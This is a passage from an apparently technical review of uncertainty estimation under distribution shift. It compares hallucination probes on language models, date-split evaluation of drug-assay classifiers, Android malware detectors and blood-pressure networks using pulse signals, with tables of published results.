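Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found something close to this. They trained over 2,000 probes on two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The test data consist of three collections of questions with short answers, one of medical research questions with long answers, and two of news articles to summarise. Every main experiment used 1,800 training examples, which moved further from the test data in five steps:

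1. Training data from the same collection as the test data.
2. Many other collections, some with the same task and some with another.
3. One other collection with the same task.
4. Several collections with another task, such as summaries when the test consists of questions.
5. One collection with another task.

The score is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as an analyst rejects the most uncertain ones. It is 1 for the best possible rejection order, 0 for a random order and negative for anything worse than random. Unlike the area under the retention curve, it does not automatically improve when the language model makes fewer errors. Another language model rates each answer's quality on a continuous scale, based on its factual agreement with a reference answer.

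The table gives the PRR for short answers from Llama.

| Estimator | Same collection | Many other collections | One other, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention-based probe | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
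| Hybrid of probe and token probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The best probes beat token probability by 0.06 on familiar data but lost that lead when the training data came from elsewhere. On Gemma, they led by only 0.02 on familiar data (0.66 against 0.64), and no probe or existing hybrid kept that lead in any of the four shifted settings. Across both models, the only method that beat token probability on shifted short answers was the hybrid in the table, which led by 0.02 in the mildest setting.

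Results on familiar data also did not help in choosing among the methods. The study's main comparison includes 12: seven probes, four hybrids and token probability. For short answers, a new calculation from the study's results gives a rank correlation (tau) of 0.02 for Llama and −0.03 for Gemma between the methods' order on the same collection and their order after training on several collections with another task.

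Only the probe's training data differ between columns, while the language model and the test questions stay the same. Token probability has the same score in every column because it uses no such training data. The experiment therefore shows that probes depend on familiar training data, but it cannot show whether token probability becomes less reliable when the questions cover a subject unfamiliar to the language model.

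#### Long answers

No method worked on long answers under shift. The middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.32 on familiar data for both models, but only 0.03 and 0.01 when trained on many other collections. Token probability was no better than chance even without a shift, at −0.01 and −0.10. The probe still scored nominally higher, but either score would be of little use to a user.

The results also depend on how answers are scored. When a language model judged the answers in place of the usual quality score, the Llama probe's PRR for long answers under the mildest shift was 0.14 instead of 0.03. A probe trained on the judge's verdicts and tested against the usual score had a PRR of −0.08 on long answers, even on familiar data. Changing the definition of a good answer is a concept shift for the probe, and it can't be detected from the hidden states.

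#### Causes of the failures and a repair

Stacey and colleagues found that the information remains in the hidden states under shift, since linear probes trained separately on each collection still work well there. But the relation between the hidden states and correctness changes, as in the example with the rotated line.

Some design choices that had little effect on familiar data had a much larger effect under shift. Averaged over both language models, probes on a middle layer had a PRR of 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 when trained on another task. Probes on the last layer scored 0.52 and −0.05. Reading only the last token of the answer, instead of averaging all its tokens, barely changed the score on familiar data (0.57 against 0.58) but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.09 when the probe was trained on another task. A developer who tunes a probe only on familiar data could easily pick a version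 that does poorly under shift.

Their fix, Hybrid Back-Off, combines the middle-layer probe with token probability. It measures how far each new answer's hidden state lies from the training examples and gives token probability more weight as the distance grows. For short answers from Llama, its PRR was 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 under the mildest shift and 0.57 in the other three settings. It therefore kept the probe's advantage where there was one and otherwise matched token probability. It does not help with long answers, for which token probability is useless. The published version ranks the whole test set before combining the scores, so a service that answers one question at a time would have to adapt it.

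#### Studies with better transfer

Earlier papers disagree on whether probes transfer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple and elaborate detectors performed near chance outside their training data, even when moved between similar question-answering tasks. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) found that a linear probe lost very little accuracy when moved between news collections.

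*A Single Direction of Truth* and Stacey and colleagues both used the XSum and CNN/DailyMail collections, so the news articles do not explain the difference. However, their tasks differ. *A Single Direction of Truth* tests whether a document supports its final sentence, using a probe on the hidden states of a second model that reads the text. Stacey and colleagues assess how factually consistent a model's own summary is with a reference. The first task may vary less across news sources.

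*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect invented names and other entities in text from one language model transferred well to text from four others. The model generating the text changed but the kind of text stayed much the same, so this result does not conflict with failures on new tasks. It is relevant to users of commercial models, who cannot see the hidden states but could run the text through an open model with a probe.

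Stacey and colleagues surveyed this literature and found no two papers that used the same combination of shifted data sets. Of the papers, 54% tested only one kind of shift, and 46% left out a strong estimator that needs no training, such as token probability. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether a probe that still works on new data is worth training.

### New subjects in longer texts

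*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a change of subject. It compares 19 sets of internal features on seven collections of questions. Probes on raw hidden states and on attention were the hardest to beat on familiar data, but they lost much of their advantage on other collections, especially those with a different answer format. Compressed features, such as the ten highest token probabilities at each step or a summary of how widely the hidden states spread, kept more of their performance.

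They then trained probes on all seven collections together and applied them to free text. Three language models wrote up to 512 tokens on each of 500 subjects, in two sets of biographies and seven other domains: artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. A separate model split the texts into single factual claims, and another labelled each claim true or false, giving roughly 500 to 1,000 labelled claims per domain. The free text differed from the training collections in subject, length, format and the source of the labels, all at once.

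The comparison included token probability and related scores, semantic entropy from five samples, and probes trained on 256 marked claims from one set of biographies. No kind of estimator was consistently best. Probes with compressed features were among the strongest on average with Qwen-3-8B, but estimators that need no training were often as good or better with Gemma and Llama. The ranking also changed between domains, and several combinations of feature and domain performed close to chance.

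A user could therefore not expect a probe to do best on, say, landmarks just because it did best on the question collections. The probe may still be preferable because it takes less computation, needing only one text where semantic entropy needs five. Srey and colleagues also found that 128 to 256 marked examples were enough to train a useful probe on familiar data, and that more examples brought modest gains. Marking that many claims from the new subject may be more effective than looking for a probe that transfers without any marked claims from it.

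Both large studies found that very complex probe architectures gave little benefit under shift, but their results differ for the simplest ones. Srey and colleagues found that linear probes generally transferred better than larger ones, whereas Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could be much less robust than small neural networks, depending on how they were trained. The studies used different features, scores and language models, any of which may explain the difference.

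### Old questions and unknown training data

The evidence on text covers a narrow range of models. Both classification tasks use DistilBERT, and Seligmann and colleagues concede that ensembles may fail only with this architecture. The two large probe studies use open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

It is also unclear which text is new to a language model, because developers seldom publish its full training data and several of the question datasets in these studies have been public since 2017. The questions and answers in TriviaQA, for example, may be new to a probe but have appeared many times in the language model's training data. Token probability might look reliable on such questions partly because the model has memorized them. It could be less reliable on events that happened after training ended, but none of these experiments tests that, and none reports a change of language.

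Neither Stacey and colleagues nor Srey and colleagues compare deep ensembles or dropout, so the ranking of estimators found on images cannot be checked for generated answers. Training several large language models from different random starts would be very expensive, and ensembles of fine-tuned copies may have the weakness found with DistilBERT. Stated confidence is also missing from the main comparisons. The main results under shift measure only how well a score separates good answers from bad ones, not whether 80% confidence still means 80% accuracy.

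An experiment to close these gaps would ask a language model the same types of question, in several languages, about events before and after the documented end of its training data. It would compare token probability, semantic entropy, stated confidence and a probe trained only on the older questions in one language. If token probability also becomes much less useful on the later events, its lead over probes in the existing tests would partly reflect questions whose answers were in the model's training data.

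## Records split by date

A deployed model is applied to records that did not exist when it was trained. Researchers can reproduce this with dated records by training on the oldest, calibrating on later ones and testing on the latest. The test data then contain whatever mixture of covariate, label and concept shift occurred, and researchers don't have to guess which group to hold out. The weather and shipping tests in Shifts also used later records, but they changed the climate or the wind too.

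Splitting records by date reproduces deployment imperfectly, because an archive contains only the cases someone chose to measure. A date split is still closer to deployment than the two splits researchers use more often.

### Random and similarity-based splits

Chemists usually develop drugs in series, families of compounds with a common core. A random split puts members of the same series in both the training and the test data, so the model is tested on near copies of compounds it was trained on, and the performance estimate is too optimistic. The usual alternative groups compounds by structure and keeps each group on one side of the split. This estimate is often too pessimistic, because chemists keep making variants of compounds they have already measured. *Temporal Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Under Distribution Shift* (Svensson, Friesacher and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier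 comparison of random, structural and date-based splits on data from the drug company Merck, in which the split by date gave the estimate closest to the true predictive performance.

A random split also hides label shift. *Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) examines 15 assays (standardised laboratory tests) at the drug company AstraZeneca. In one assay, 72% of the compounds in the second of five periods were active, compared with 8% in the last. With a random split, about 35% of the compounds in both the training and the test data would be active, so the test could not show how an estimator performs when that share changes.

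Public chemical databases rarely allow a proper split by date, because they usually record when a result was published. Publication may come long after the experiment, and results may be published in a different order from the experiments.

### The AstraZeneca experiment

Seven of the 15 assays each belong to a single project and measure whether a compound acts on that project's target protein. They contain 5,082 to 14,605 compounds each. The other eight are general assays, with 12,875 to 92,161 compounds each, and measure properties that matter for almost any drug, such as solubility or a dangerous effect on the heart. Friesacher and colleagues turned every measurement into a yes-or-no label. In most project assays, for example, a compound counts as active if a concentration below 1 micromole per litre halves the protein's activity.

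They then split each assay by date:

1. Sort the compounds by the date of measurement and cut them into five periods of roughly equal size.
2. Train on period 1, use period 2 to choose the model's settings and fit any recalibration, and test on period 3.
3. Train on periods 1 and 2, calibrate on period 3 and test on period 4.
4. Train on periods 1 to 3, calibrate on period 4 and test on period 5.

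This gives three training sets per assay, or 45 in total. The input for each compound is a list of 4,096 zeros and ones that mark which small structural features are present.

The comparison covers a random forest (the average of many separately trained decision trees), a plain network, a deep ensemble of 25 networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 400 passes, and Bayes By Backprop. Friesacher and colleagues also recalibrated each model in two ways. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to the calibration period and converts a model's score s into a new probability:

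p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Platt scaling can adjust to a new base rate because its constant b, which has no equivalent in temperature scaling, can move every prediction in the same direction.

The second method, Venn-ABERS, adds the new compound to the calibration data twice, once with each label, and fits an isotonic curve each time. The two curves give a lower and an upper probability, which the method merges into one.

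To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the test compounds by predicted probability, split them into ten equal groups and averaged the gaps between each group's predicted and actual share of desirable compounds. Because this measure covers only one label, it can detect label shift that the expected calibration error (ECE) misses.

### Shift in labels and in chemical structure

Friesacher and colleagues measured label shift as the difference in the share of desirable compounds between the training and test periods. An appendix to their preprint lists these shares, and the table includes three of them.

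| Assay | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project assay TB-1 | 68% | 53% | 42% | 24% | 36% |
| Project assay TB-7 | 30% | 72% | 47% | 19% | 8% |
| Metabolic stability (general) | 34% | 33% | 36% | 42% | 37% |

About 50% of the compounds are active in the training data for a model trained on the first three periods of TB-7. If the change were a pure label shift, a predicted probability of 0.50 should become 0.08 in the last period.

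For shift in chemical structure, they used the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from the similarity of two compounds, which is the number of structural features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. The discrepancy is the average similarity within the training set, plus the average within the test set, minus twice the average between the two. If the averages are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15, it is 0.20. For two identical sets it is zero. (The published formula leaves out the word "twice", without which identical sets would not score zero.)

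The project assays generally shifted more on both measures, probably because a project team works through one chemical series after another, while a general assay receives compounds from many projects at once. A table in the preprint appears to give the discrepancy between the calibration and test periods, although it is captioned as label shift. Its values range from 0.017 to 0.130 for project assays and from 0.004 to 0.029 for general assays.

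The two kinds of assay did not clearly differ in the share of test compounds whose core structure also occurred in the training data. A split based only on core structures could therefore have missed the difference in shift between them.

### Deep ensembles on stable and shifting assays

The table counts the tests in which each estimator was among the best, meaning that no other estimator did significantly better. It covers 21 tests on project assays and 24 on general assays.

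| Estimator | Project assays, likelihood | Project assays, calibration | General assays, likelihood | General assays, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 13 | 11 | not stated | 5 |
| Deep ensemble | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Dropout | much fewer | much fewer | 8 | 7 |
| Bayes By Backprop | much fewer | much fewer | 7 | 11 |

The deep ensemble was clearly better calibrated than the plain network on the general assays, but barely better on the project assays, where the data changed more. On corrupted photographs, by contrast, the ensemble's lead grew with the corruption. Friesacher and colleagues suggest that a company may do best with a single network for strongly shifting assays, since training 25 networks takes far more computation and brings little benefit.

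They suspect the reason is label shift, which averaging cannot correct. The evidence is indirect. Project assays also shifted more in structure and had fewer compounds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labels. In two tests where labels changed a lot and structures little, the models did about as well as on other project assays. The single networks had higher calibration errors on the project assays, which left room for improvement, so good calibration can't explain the result.

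Bayes By Backprop had very uneven results. In the latest period, it had the best AUROC on metabolic stability (0.745), but on solubility it was close to chance (0.511), while the plain network reached 0.780. On one project assay its AUROC was 0.289, far worse than guessing. Friesacher and colleagues used the same prior variance throughout and think tuning it could help.

The counts in the table need some caution because the significance tests compare ten training runs from different random starts. The tests account for chance variation in training, but not in which compounds were in the test period. Ensembles vary very little between runs, so tiny differences can count as significant.

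### Recalibration on the preceding period

For the deep ensemble in the latest period, recalibration gave the best result on four of the seven project assays and four of the eight general ones. It helped less as the test compounds became less similar to the calibration compounds.

The calibration errors below come from the preprint of Friesacher and colleagues and compare a strongly shifting assay with a stable one.

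| Assay and training periods | Forest | Forest, Platt | Forest, Venn-ABERS | Network | Network, Platt | Network, Venn-ABERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB-1, period 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TB-1, periods 1 and 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| TB-1, periods 1 to 3 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Metabolic stability, periods 1 to 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

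On metabolic stability, Venn-ABERS brought both models close to good calibration. On TB-1, recalibration halved the forest's error in the second test and increased it by half in the third. Each TB-1 test period has only about 1,000 compounds, so even a perfectly calibrated model could show an error of about 0.04, and small differences in the TB-1 rows mean little.

Shifts in the share of active compounds may explain why the effect changed direction. In the first two tests, the share fell from training to calibration and again from calibration to testing, so recalibration moved the predictions in the right direction but not far enough. In the third test, the share fell from an average of 54% in training to 24% in calibration, then rose to 36% in testing. The forest also ranked compounds worse than chance in that test, with an AUROC of 0.44, and a rising recalibration curve can't correct this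 because it doesn't reorder the compounds.

A new calculation from the preprint's figures shows the same pattern across the project assays. In eight of the 21 tests, the share kept moving in one direction from training to calibration to testing, and Platt scaling improved the forest's negative log-likelihood in all eight. In the other 13, the share reversed direction, and Platt scaling improved the forest's score in only seven. For the plain network, Platt scaling improved the score in seven of the eight tests and six of the 13. The pattern is plausible but not established, because the eight tests come from only four assays.

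TB-3 illustrates both outcomes. In its first test, the share of active compounds went from 78% to 69% and back to 79%, and Platt scaling worsened the forest's score from 0.52 to 0.64. In its third test, the share rose from 75% to 88% to 96%, and the score improved from 0.33 to 0.20. Recalibration on the preceding period thus relies on recent changes lasting, and a company needs fresh labels to check whether they do.

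### Changes of rank over time

A split by date can be repeated as the archive grows, which lets researchers check whether the best estimator stays the best. At AstraZeneca, the best estimator often changed. Judged by likelihood, one estimator stayed among the best in all three tests on seven of the 15 assays, compared with only four when judged by calibration error. For likelihood, the estimator that stayed among the best was dropout on TB-1, the plain network on TB-6, the deep ensemble on TB-7 and three general assays, and the random forest on one drug metabolism assay.

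Friesacher and colleagues conclude that a company should compare its classifiers again whenever it adds newer data. But it is unclear from this design why the order changed, because each later test has both a different test period and a larger training set. An estimator might move up because the chemistry changed or because it benefits more from extra data. Training on only the latest period each time would keep the amount of data roughly constant and separate the two explanations better. Even then, labels, structures and laboratory practice could all have changed together.

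The results also come from a single company. The data are confidential, so outsiders can use the published code but cannot repeat the analysis. A company with different targets and ways of choosing compounds might find a different ranking.

### Predicting the measured value

Svensson and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ten AstraZeneca assays, but predicted the measured potency itself instead of a yes-or-no label. They compared a random forest, a deep ensemble of 50 networks and dropout with 500 passes. The uncertainty was the variance of the members' predictions, which covers only knowledge uncertainty. They then corrected the predicted spread with a straight line fitted to the calibration period:

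σ′ = a·σ + b

The constant b can make up for some of the measurement noise that disagreement between members leaves out.

No estimator was consistently best. The deep ensemble and dropout were usually indistinguishable, and whether the forest beat them depended on the assay, the score and the period. On one project assay, the ensemble was always among the best by squared error and likelihood, but the forest was better calibrated in two of the three tests.

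Predictions were less accurate on the project assays, where potencies shifted over time, but calibration was not generally worse. Most of the intervals, at 90% and other levels, had coverage fairly close to the target. Svensson and colleagues therefore doubt that distribution shift generally harms calibration.

This seems to contradict the results on yes-or-no labels, perhaps partly because of the labels themselves. Suppose the potencies in an assay follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a compound counts as active above 6. If the mean falls by half a standard deviation, from 6.0 to 5.6, the active share drops from 50% to 31%. A threshold can therefore turn a modest change in potency into a large label shift. It also hides whether an inactive compound narrowly missed the threshold or had no effect.

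Friesacher and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the results of another regression study by the same group, which used all 15 assays. In that study, ensembles and Bayesian networks did improve on the plain network for project assays, and the ranking of the methods on general assays was more stable over time.

Svensson and colleagues tested the regression models only on compounds with exact values, which leaves out many of the compounds a model would meet in use. In most of the ten assays, 30% to 60% of the results give only a limit, such as "potency below 3". The good coverage may therefore not extend to weak compounds, which make up most of those left out. Adding the limits to the training data did not generally improve the models.

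They also examined one project assay whose compounds and potencies both changed sharply. A forest trained on one period gave high uncertainty for nearly every compound. With two periods of training data, its uncertainty showed no visible relation to a compound's distance from that data. The groups of compounds with the highest uncertainty were not also the furthest from the training data until the forest had three periods to train on. An estimator may therefore need several periods of data before its uncertainty is useful for finding unfamiliar compounds.

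### Malicious software on Android phones

Malicious software changes over time because developers write new malicious programs and because phones and ordinary apps change. This drift differs from deliberate evasion, in which an attacker alters a program until a particular detector accepts it. *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) tests the two separately, and only its results on shift are relevant to this section.

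They combined four neural detectors with six estimators: the plain network, temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and a weighted version of that ensemble. To study drift over time, they used 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016. They conclude that uncertainty helps somewhat under shift, provided that users trust only predictions below some level of uncertainty, and they consider approximate Bayesian methods promising for this purpose.

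A second test changed the source of the apps as well as their date. Li and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from before 2013 and tested them on apps collected in 2013 by VirusShare, a repository of suspected malware. The table gives each detector's negative log-likelihood on the new apps (lower is better).

| Estimator | DeepDrebin | MultimodalNN | DeepDroid | Droidetec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
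| Plain network | 5.52 | 4.05 | 3.44 | 2.22 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.65 | 1.45 | 2.09 | 1.66 |
| Dropout | 1.48 | 4.61 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Variational inference | 0.64 | 2.32 | 2.44 | 2.14 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.43 | 2.24 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| Weighted ensemble | 3.08 | 2.21 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

Each detector had a different best estimator. The deep ensemble always beat the plain network, as it did on corrupted photographs, but it was the best estimator only for Droidetec. Only DeepDrebin with variational inference did better than 0.69, the score of a detector that gives every app a 50% chance of being malicious. On familiar apps, that version had been the least accurate of DeepDrebin's six. Variational inference showed a similar reversal in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on shifted digits.

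The ranking of estimators on familiar apps predicted their ranking under shift fairly well by likelihood, but poorly by ECE. In a new calculation across the four detectors, Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 by likelihood and from −0.40 to 0.47 by ECE. Some of the disagreement by ECE is noise, because every estimator's ECE on familiar apps was 0.015 or less, which left only small differences to rank.

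A year of ordinary drift would probably cause much smaller failures than these. About 12% of the training apps were malicious, compared with 97% of the apps from VirusShare, which collects suspicious programs. Under a pure label shift of this size, the odds that an app is malicious rise by a factor of 277, so a predicted risk of 1% should become 74%. The apps that phone users install would not change so abruptly, and the order of the estimators in the table may not apply to them.

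## Audio and sensor recordings from other devices, people and places

When a dataset is split by date, the training and test data usually come from the same organisation, and often from the same equipment. An external test set also differs from the training data in who collected it, and in the equipment or location. A company faces such a change when it trains a model on recordings from one group of people and then sells a device that uses it to everyone.

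### Blood pressure from pulse signals

Smartwatches and medical finger clips shine light into the skin and measure how much the tissue reflects or lets through. This amount changes with every heartbeat, and the recording is called a photoplethysmogram (PPG). A neural network that estimates blood pressure from PPG could replace the inflatable cuff, which is unsuited to continuous monitoring.

Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, trained such networks on ten-second recordings from 1,158 surgical patients. They used 90 other patients to select the best version of each network, 45 to recalibrate it and 144 to test it on familiar data. They then tested the networks on four public collections.

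| Collection | People | Recordings | Length | Origin | Mean systolic pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test | 144 | 57,600 | 10 s | surgery | 115 |
| BCG | 40 | 3,063 | 5 s | mostly healthy people in a laboratory | 121 |
| Sensors | 1,195 | 11,102 | 5 s | intensive care | 134 |
| UCI | 10,793 | 410,596 | 5 s | intensive care | 132 |
| PPGBP | 218 | 619 | 2.1 s | people with cardiovascular disease | 128 |

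Systolic pressure is the peak during a heartbeat, and diastolic pressure is the low point between beats. Moulaeifard and colleagues measured the change in systolic pressure with the earth mover's distance, which is how far, on average, one collection's readings would have to move to match another's distribution. The distance was 19 mmHg for Sensors, 16 for UCI, 13 for PPGBP and 6 for BCG. These distances nearly equal the differences between the means, so the main change in the labels was that pressures were higher in the outside collections.

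They trained the networks with two different losses. With the Gaussian loss, a network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each recording, and training minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the true pressure. A large variance reduces the penalty for an error but costs something on every recording, so the network learns to raise it only where it tends to be wrong. With the squared-error loss, a network outputs a single number, and its only uncertainty is the disagreement between ensemble members or dropout passes.

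With each loss, they compared a single network, Monte Carlo dropout at rates of 4% and 40%, and an ensemble of five. They trained each single network and each dropout network five times and reported the median. They then used the 45 patients to recalibrate with temperature scaling, isotonic regression from predicted variance to squared error, and a form of conformal prediction that divides each held-out error by the predicted spread.

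### The Winkler score

Moulaeifard and colleagues judged the intervals by the Winkler score. For an interval from L to U with a target coverage of 1 − α, it is

W = (U − L) + (2/α) · d

where d is the distance by which the true value lies outside the interval, or zero if it lies inside. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a network gives a 95% interval of 100 to 140 mmHg. If the true pressure is 130, the score is the interval's width, 40. If it is 150, which is 10 mmHg above the interval, the score is 40 + 40 × 10 = 440. An interval of 90 to 150 scores 60 in both cases. If these are the only two possible pressures, the narrower interval has the better expected score only when the chance of 150 is below 5%. The study averages the scores for intervals of one and two standard deviations, which should cover about 68% and 95% of the readings.

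Like the area under the retention curve, this score depends on both the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of the uncertainty estimates. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with a constant spread, even perfect intervals score about 4.9 times the mean absolute error on average. The Gaussian ensemble with conformal prediction scored 62 on familiar patients and 106 on UCI. Under these assumptions, perfect intervals would have scored 60 and 93, so about three quarters of the deterioration came from larger errors.

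### Accuracy inside and outside

The table gives the mean absolute error for systolic pressure in mmHg.

| Loss and estimator | Familiar | BCG | Sensors | UCI | PPGBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, single network | 12.8 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Gaussian, 4% dropout | 12.6 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| Gaussian, 40% dropout | 12.3 | 12.2 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 17.1 |
| Gaussian, ensemble | 12.3 | 12.8 | 18.3 | 19.1 | 16.8 |
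| Squared error, single network | 12.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 19.4 | 19.5 |
| Squared error, 4% dropout | 12.5 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 21.1 | 20.7 |
| Squared error, 40% dropout | 12.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Squared error, ensemble | 12.2 | 13.4 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 17.1 |

On familiar patients, all eight versions are within 0.7 mmHg of each other. Moulaeifard and colleagues conclude that the ensembles' advantage over dropout becomes clear mainly on outside data. This holds on average over the four external sets, where the Gaussian ensemble had a mean error of 16.7, compared with 17.1 for 40% dropout and 17.9 for the single network. But the lead over dropout comes largely from UCI and, to a lesser extent, PPGBP. On BCG, dropout beat the ensemble with both losses, as it did for vehicles in new cities.

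Diastolic pressure is a clear exception. With the squared-error loss, the ensemble did worse than 40% dropout on all four external sets, by 2.0 to 4.1 mmHg. On PPGBP, its error was 12.9 mmHg, compared with 11.4 for the median single network. The absolute error of an averaged prediction cannot exceed its members' average absolute error, so at least one member probably did very badly.

The repeated training runs support this. The middle half of the diastolic errors from the single squared-error networks spans only 0.2 mmHg on familiar patients, but 8.7 mmHg on PPGBP. The runs differ only in their random starting points, and it is almost impossible to tell from familiar data which ones will fail elsewhere. Researchers call this underspecification. An ensemble reduces the risk of relying on one bad run, although one bad member can still skew the mean prediction. Taking the median of the five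 predictions might protect better, but the study did not test it.

### Intervals before and after recalibration

The next table gives average Winkler scores for systolic pressure with the Gaussian loss, first without recalibration and then with conformal prediction.

| Estimator | Familiar | BCG | Sensors | UCI | PPGBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74, then 64 | 99, then 72 | 180, then 108 | 174, then 117 | 138, then 115 |
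| 4% dropout | 67, then 63 | 68, then 57 | 124, then 97 | 192, then 126 | 132, then 115 |
| 40% dropout | 64, then 62 | 68, then 60 | 122, then 109 | 148, then 132 | 120, then 106 |
| Ensemble | 69, then 62 | 71, then 64 | 120, then 101 | 126, then 106 | 100, then 89 |

Without recalibration, 40% dropout had better intervals than the ensemble on familiar patients. The ensemble did better on three of the four external datasets, narrowly on Sensors and by at least 20 points on UCI and PPGBP. The diastolic results follow the same pattern. This resembles the result on corrupted photographs, where the methods differed little under mild damage but ensembles outperformed the other methods as the damage increased.

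Recalibration often mattered more than the choice of estimator. On Sensors and UCI, a single network with conformal prediction had better intervals than an uncorrected ensemble of five. It also takes far fewer resources, since conformal prediction needs 45 patients with known pressures and no further training.

Moulaeifard and colleagues found that conformal prediction and temperature scaling gave the most consistent gains. Networks trained with squared error improved most, because disagreement between dropout passes or ensemble members greatly understated their errors. With 40% dropout, conformal prediction cut the systolic score on UCI from 465 to 130. The Gaussian ensemble's diastolic intervals were already good, and neither method changed them much.

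Isotonic regression had less predictable effects. It raised the Gaussian ensemble's diastolic score on PPGBP from 49 to 69, but for the squared-error ensemble it was the best of the three methods in nine of the ten combinations of pressure and collection.

### Carrying one correction factor to new people

Temperature scaling can work on outside data only if errors and predicted spread grow at about the same rate. As a rough check based on published figures, the table divides the mean absolute systolic error by the predicted spread for networks trained with the Gaussian loss. The ratio would be 0.80 if the errors were normally distributed and the spreads were correct. Higher values mean the intervals are too narrow.

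| Estimator, not recalibrated | Familiar | BCG | Sensors | UCI | PPGBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 1.54 |
| 40% dropout | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| Ensemble | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

Every version was overconfident even on familiar patients, so a constant that widened the intervals there also helped on the outside collections. For the ensemble, the ratio hardly changed on BCG and PPGBP, and the same constant remained about right. On Sensors and UCI, the ensemble's ratio rose by 15% to 18%, which left the intervals somewhat too narrow. The single network's ratio rose by 31% to 38% on the three harder collections. The ensemble's disagreement therefore tracked its growing errors more closely than the single network's predicted variance did.

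This conflicts less with the image results than it seems to. Ovadia and colleagues also found that a temperature fitted on clean photographs reduced overconfidence on corrupted ones, although much of it remained when the corruption was strong. They compared temperature scaling with ensembles as an alternative, whereas Moulaeifard and colleagues compared ensembles with and without temperature scaling.

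The change from classification to regression matters too. A network trained with squared error doesn't learn how large its errors are, so the scale of the disagreement among its predictions is arbitrary, and multiplying by one constant can correct much of the miscalibration, whereas a classifier's probabilities already have a meaningful scale. The metrics also differ. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy, while the Winkler score improves sharply when wider intervals cover some of the values that were furthest outside, even if coverage is still too low.

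Scaling by a fixed factor worked badly for the squared-error ensemble on PPGBP. On familiar patients, the members' systolic predictions had a spread of 3 mmHg, so temperature scaling multiplied it by nearly six. On PPGBP's two-second recordings, the spread was already 25 mmHg, roughly in line with the errors, and scaling raised it to about 144 mmHg. A 95% interval around a pressure of 120 would then run from about −170 to 410, and the average Winkler score rose from 99 to 431. Conformal prediction failed in the same way. Isotonic regression raised the score only to 129, probably because its step function cannot rise above the largest value it learned on the calibration patients.

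### Eight methods on pulse signals

*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, compared more estimators on similar signals. It tested eight methods with two networks, a smaller AlexNet and a larger ResNet. One task was to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from 25-second wrist recordings. The other was to estimate blood pressure, first for patients who also appeared in the training data and then for new patients.

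Besides the familiar estimators, they included quantile regression, in which the network outputs the limits of an interval directly. Their scores include the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for predicted quantities, and the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which groups predictions by their spread and measures the relative gap between spread and actual error in each group. Lower is better for every score in the table.

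| Task | Score | Best method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | ECE | AlexNet, dropout with isotonic regression | 0.048 |
| Atrial fibrillation | negative log-likelihood | ResNet, ensemble with isotonic regression | 0.682 |
| Systolic pressure, same patients | CRPS | ResNet, dropout | 5.99 |
| Systolic pressure, same patients | ENCE | AlexNet, quantile regression with isotonic regression | 0.016 |
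| Systolic pressure, new patients | CRPS | ResNet, ensemble | 8.71 |
| Systolic pressure, new patients | ENCE | ResNet, ensemble | 0.041 |
| Diastolic pressure, new patients | CRPS | ResNet, quantile regression | 5.54 |
| Diastolic pressure, new patients | ENCE | ResNet, dropout | 0.027 |

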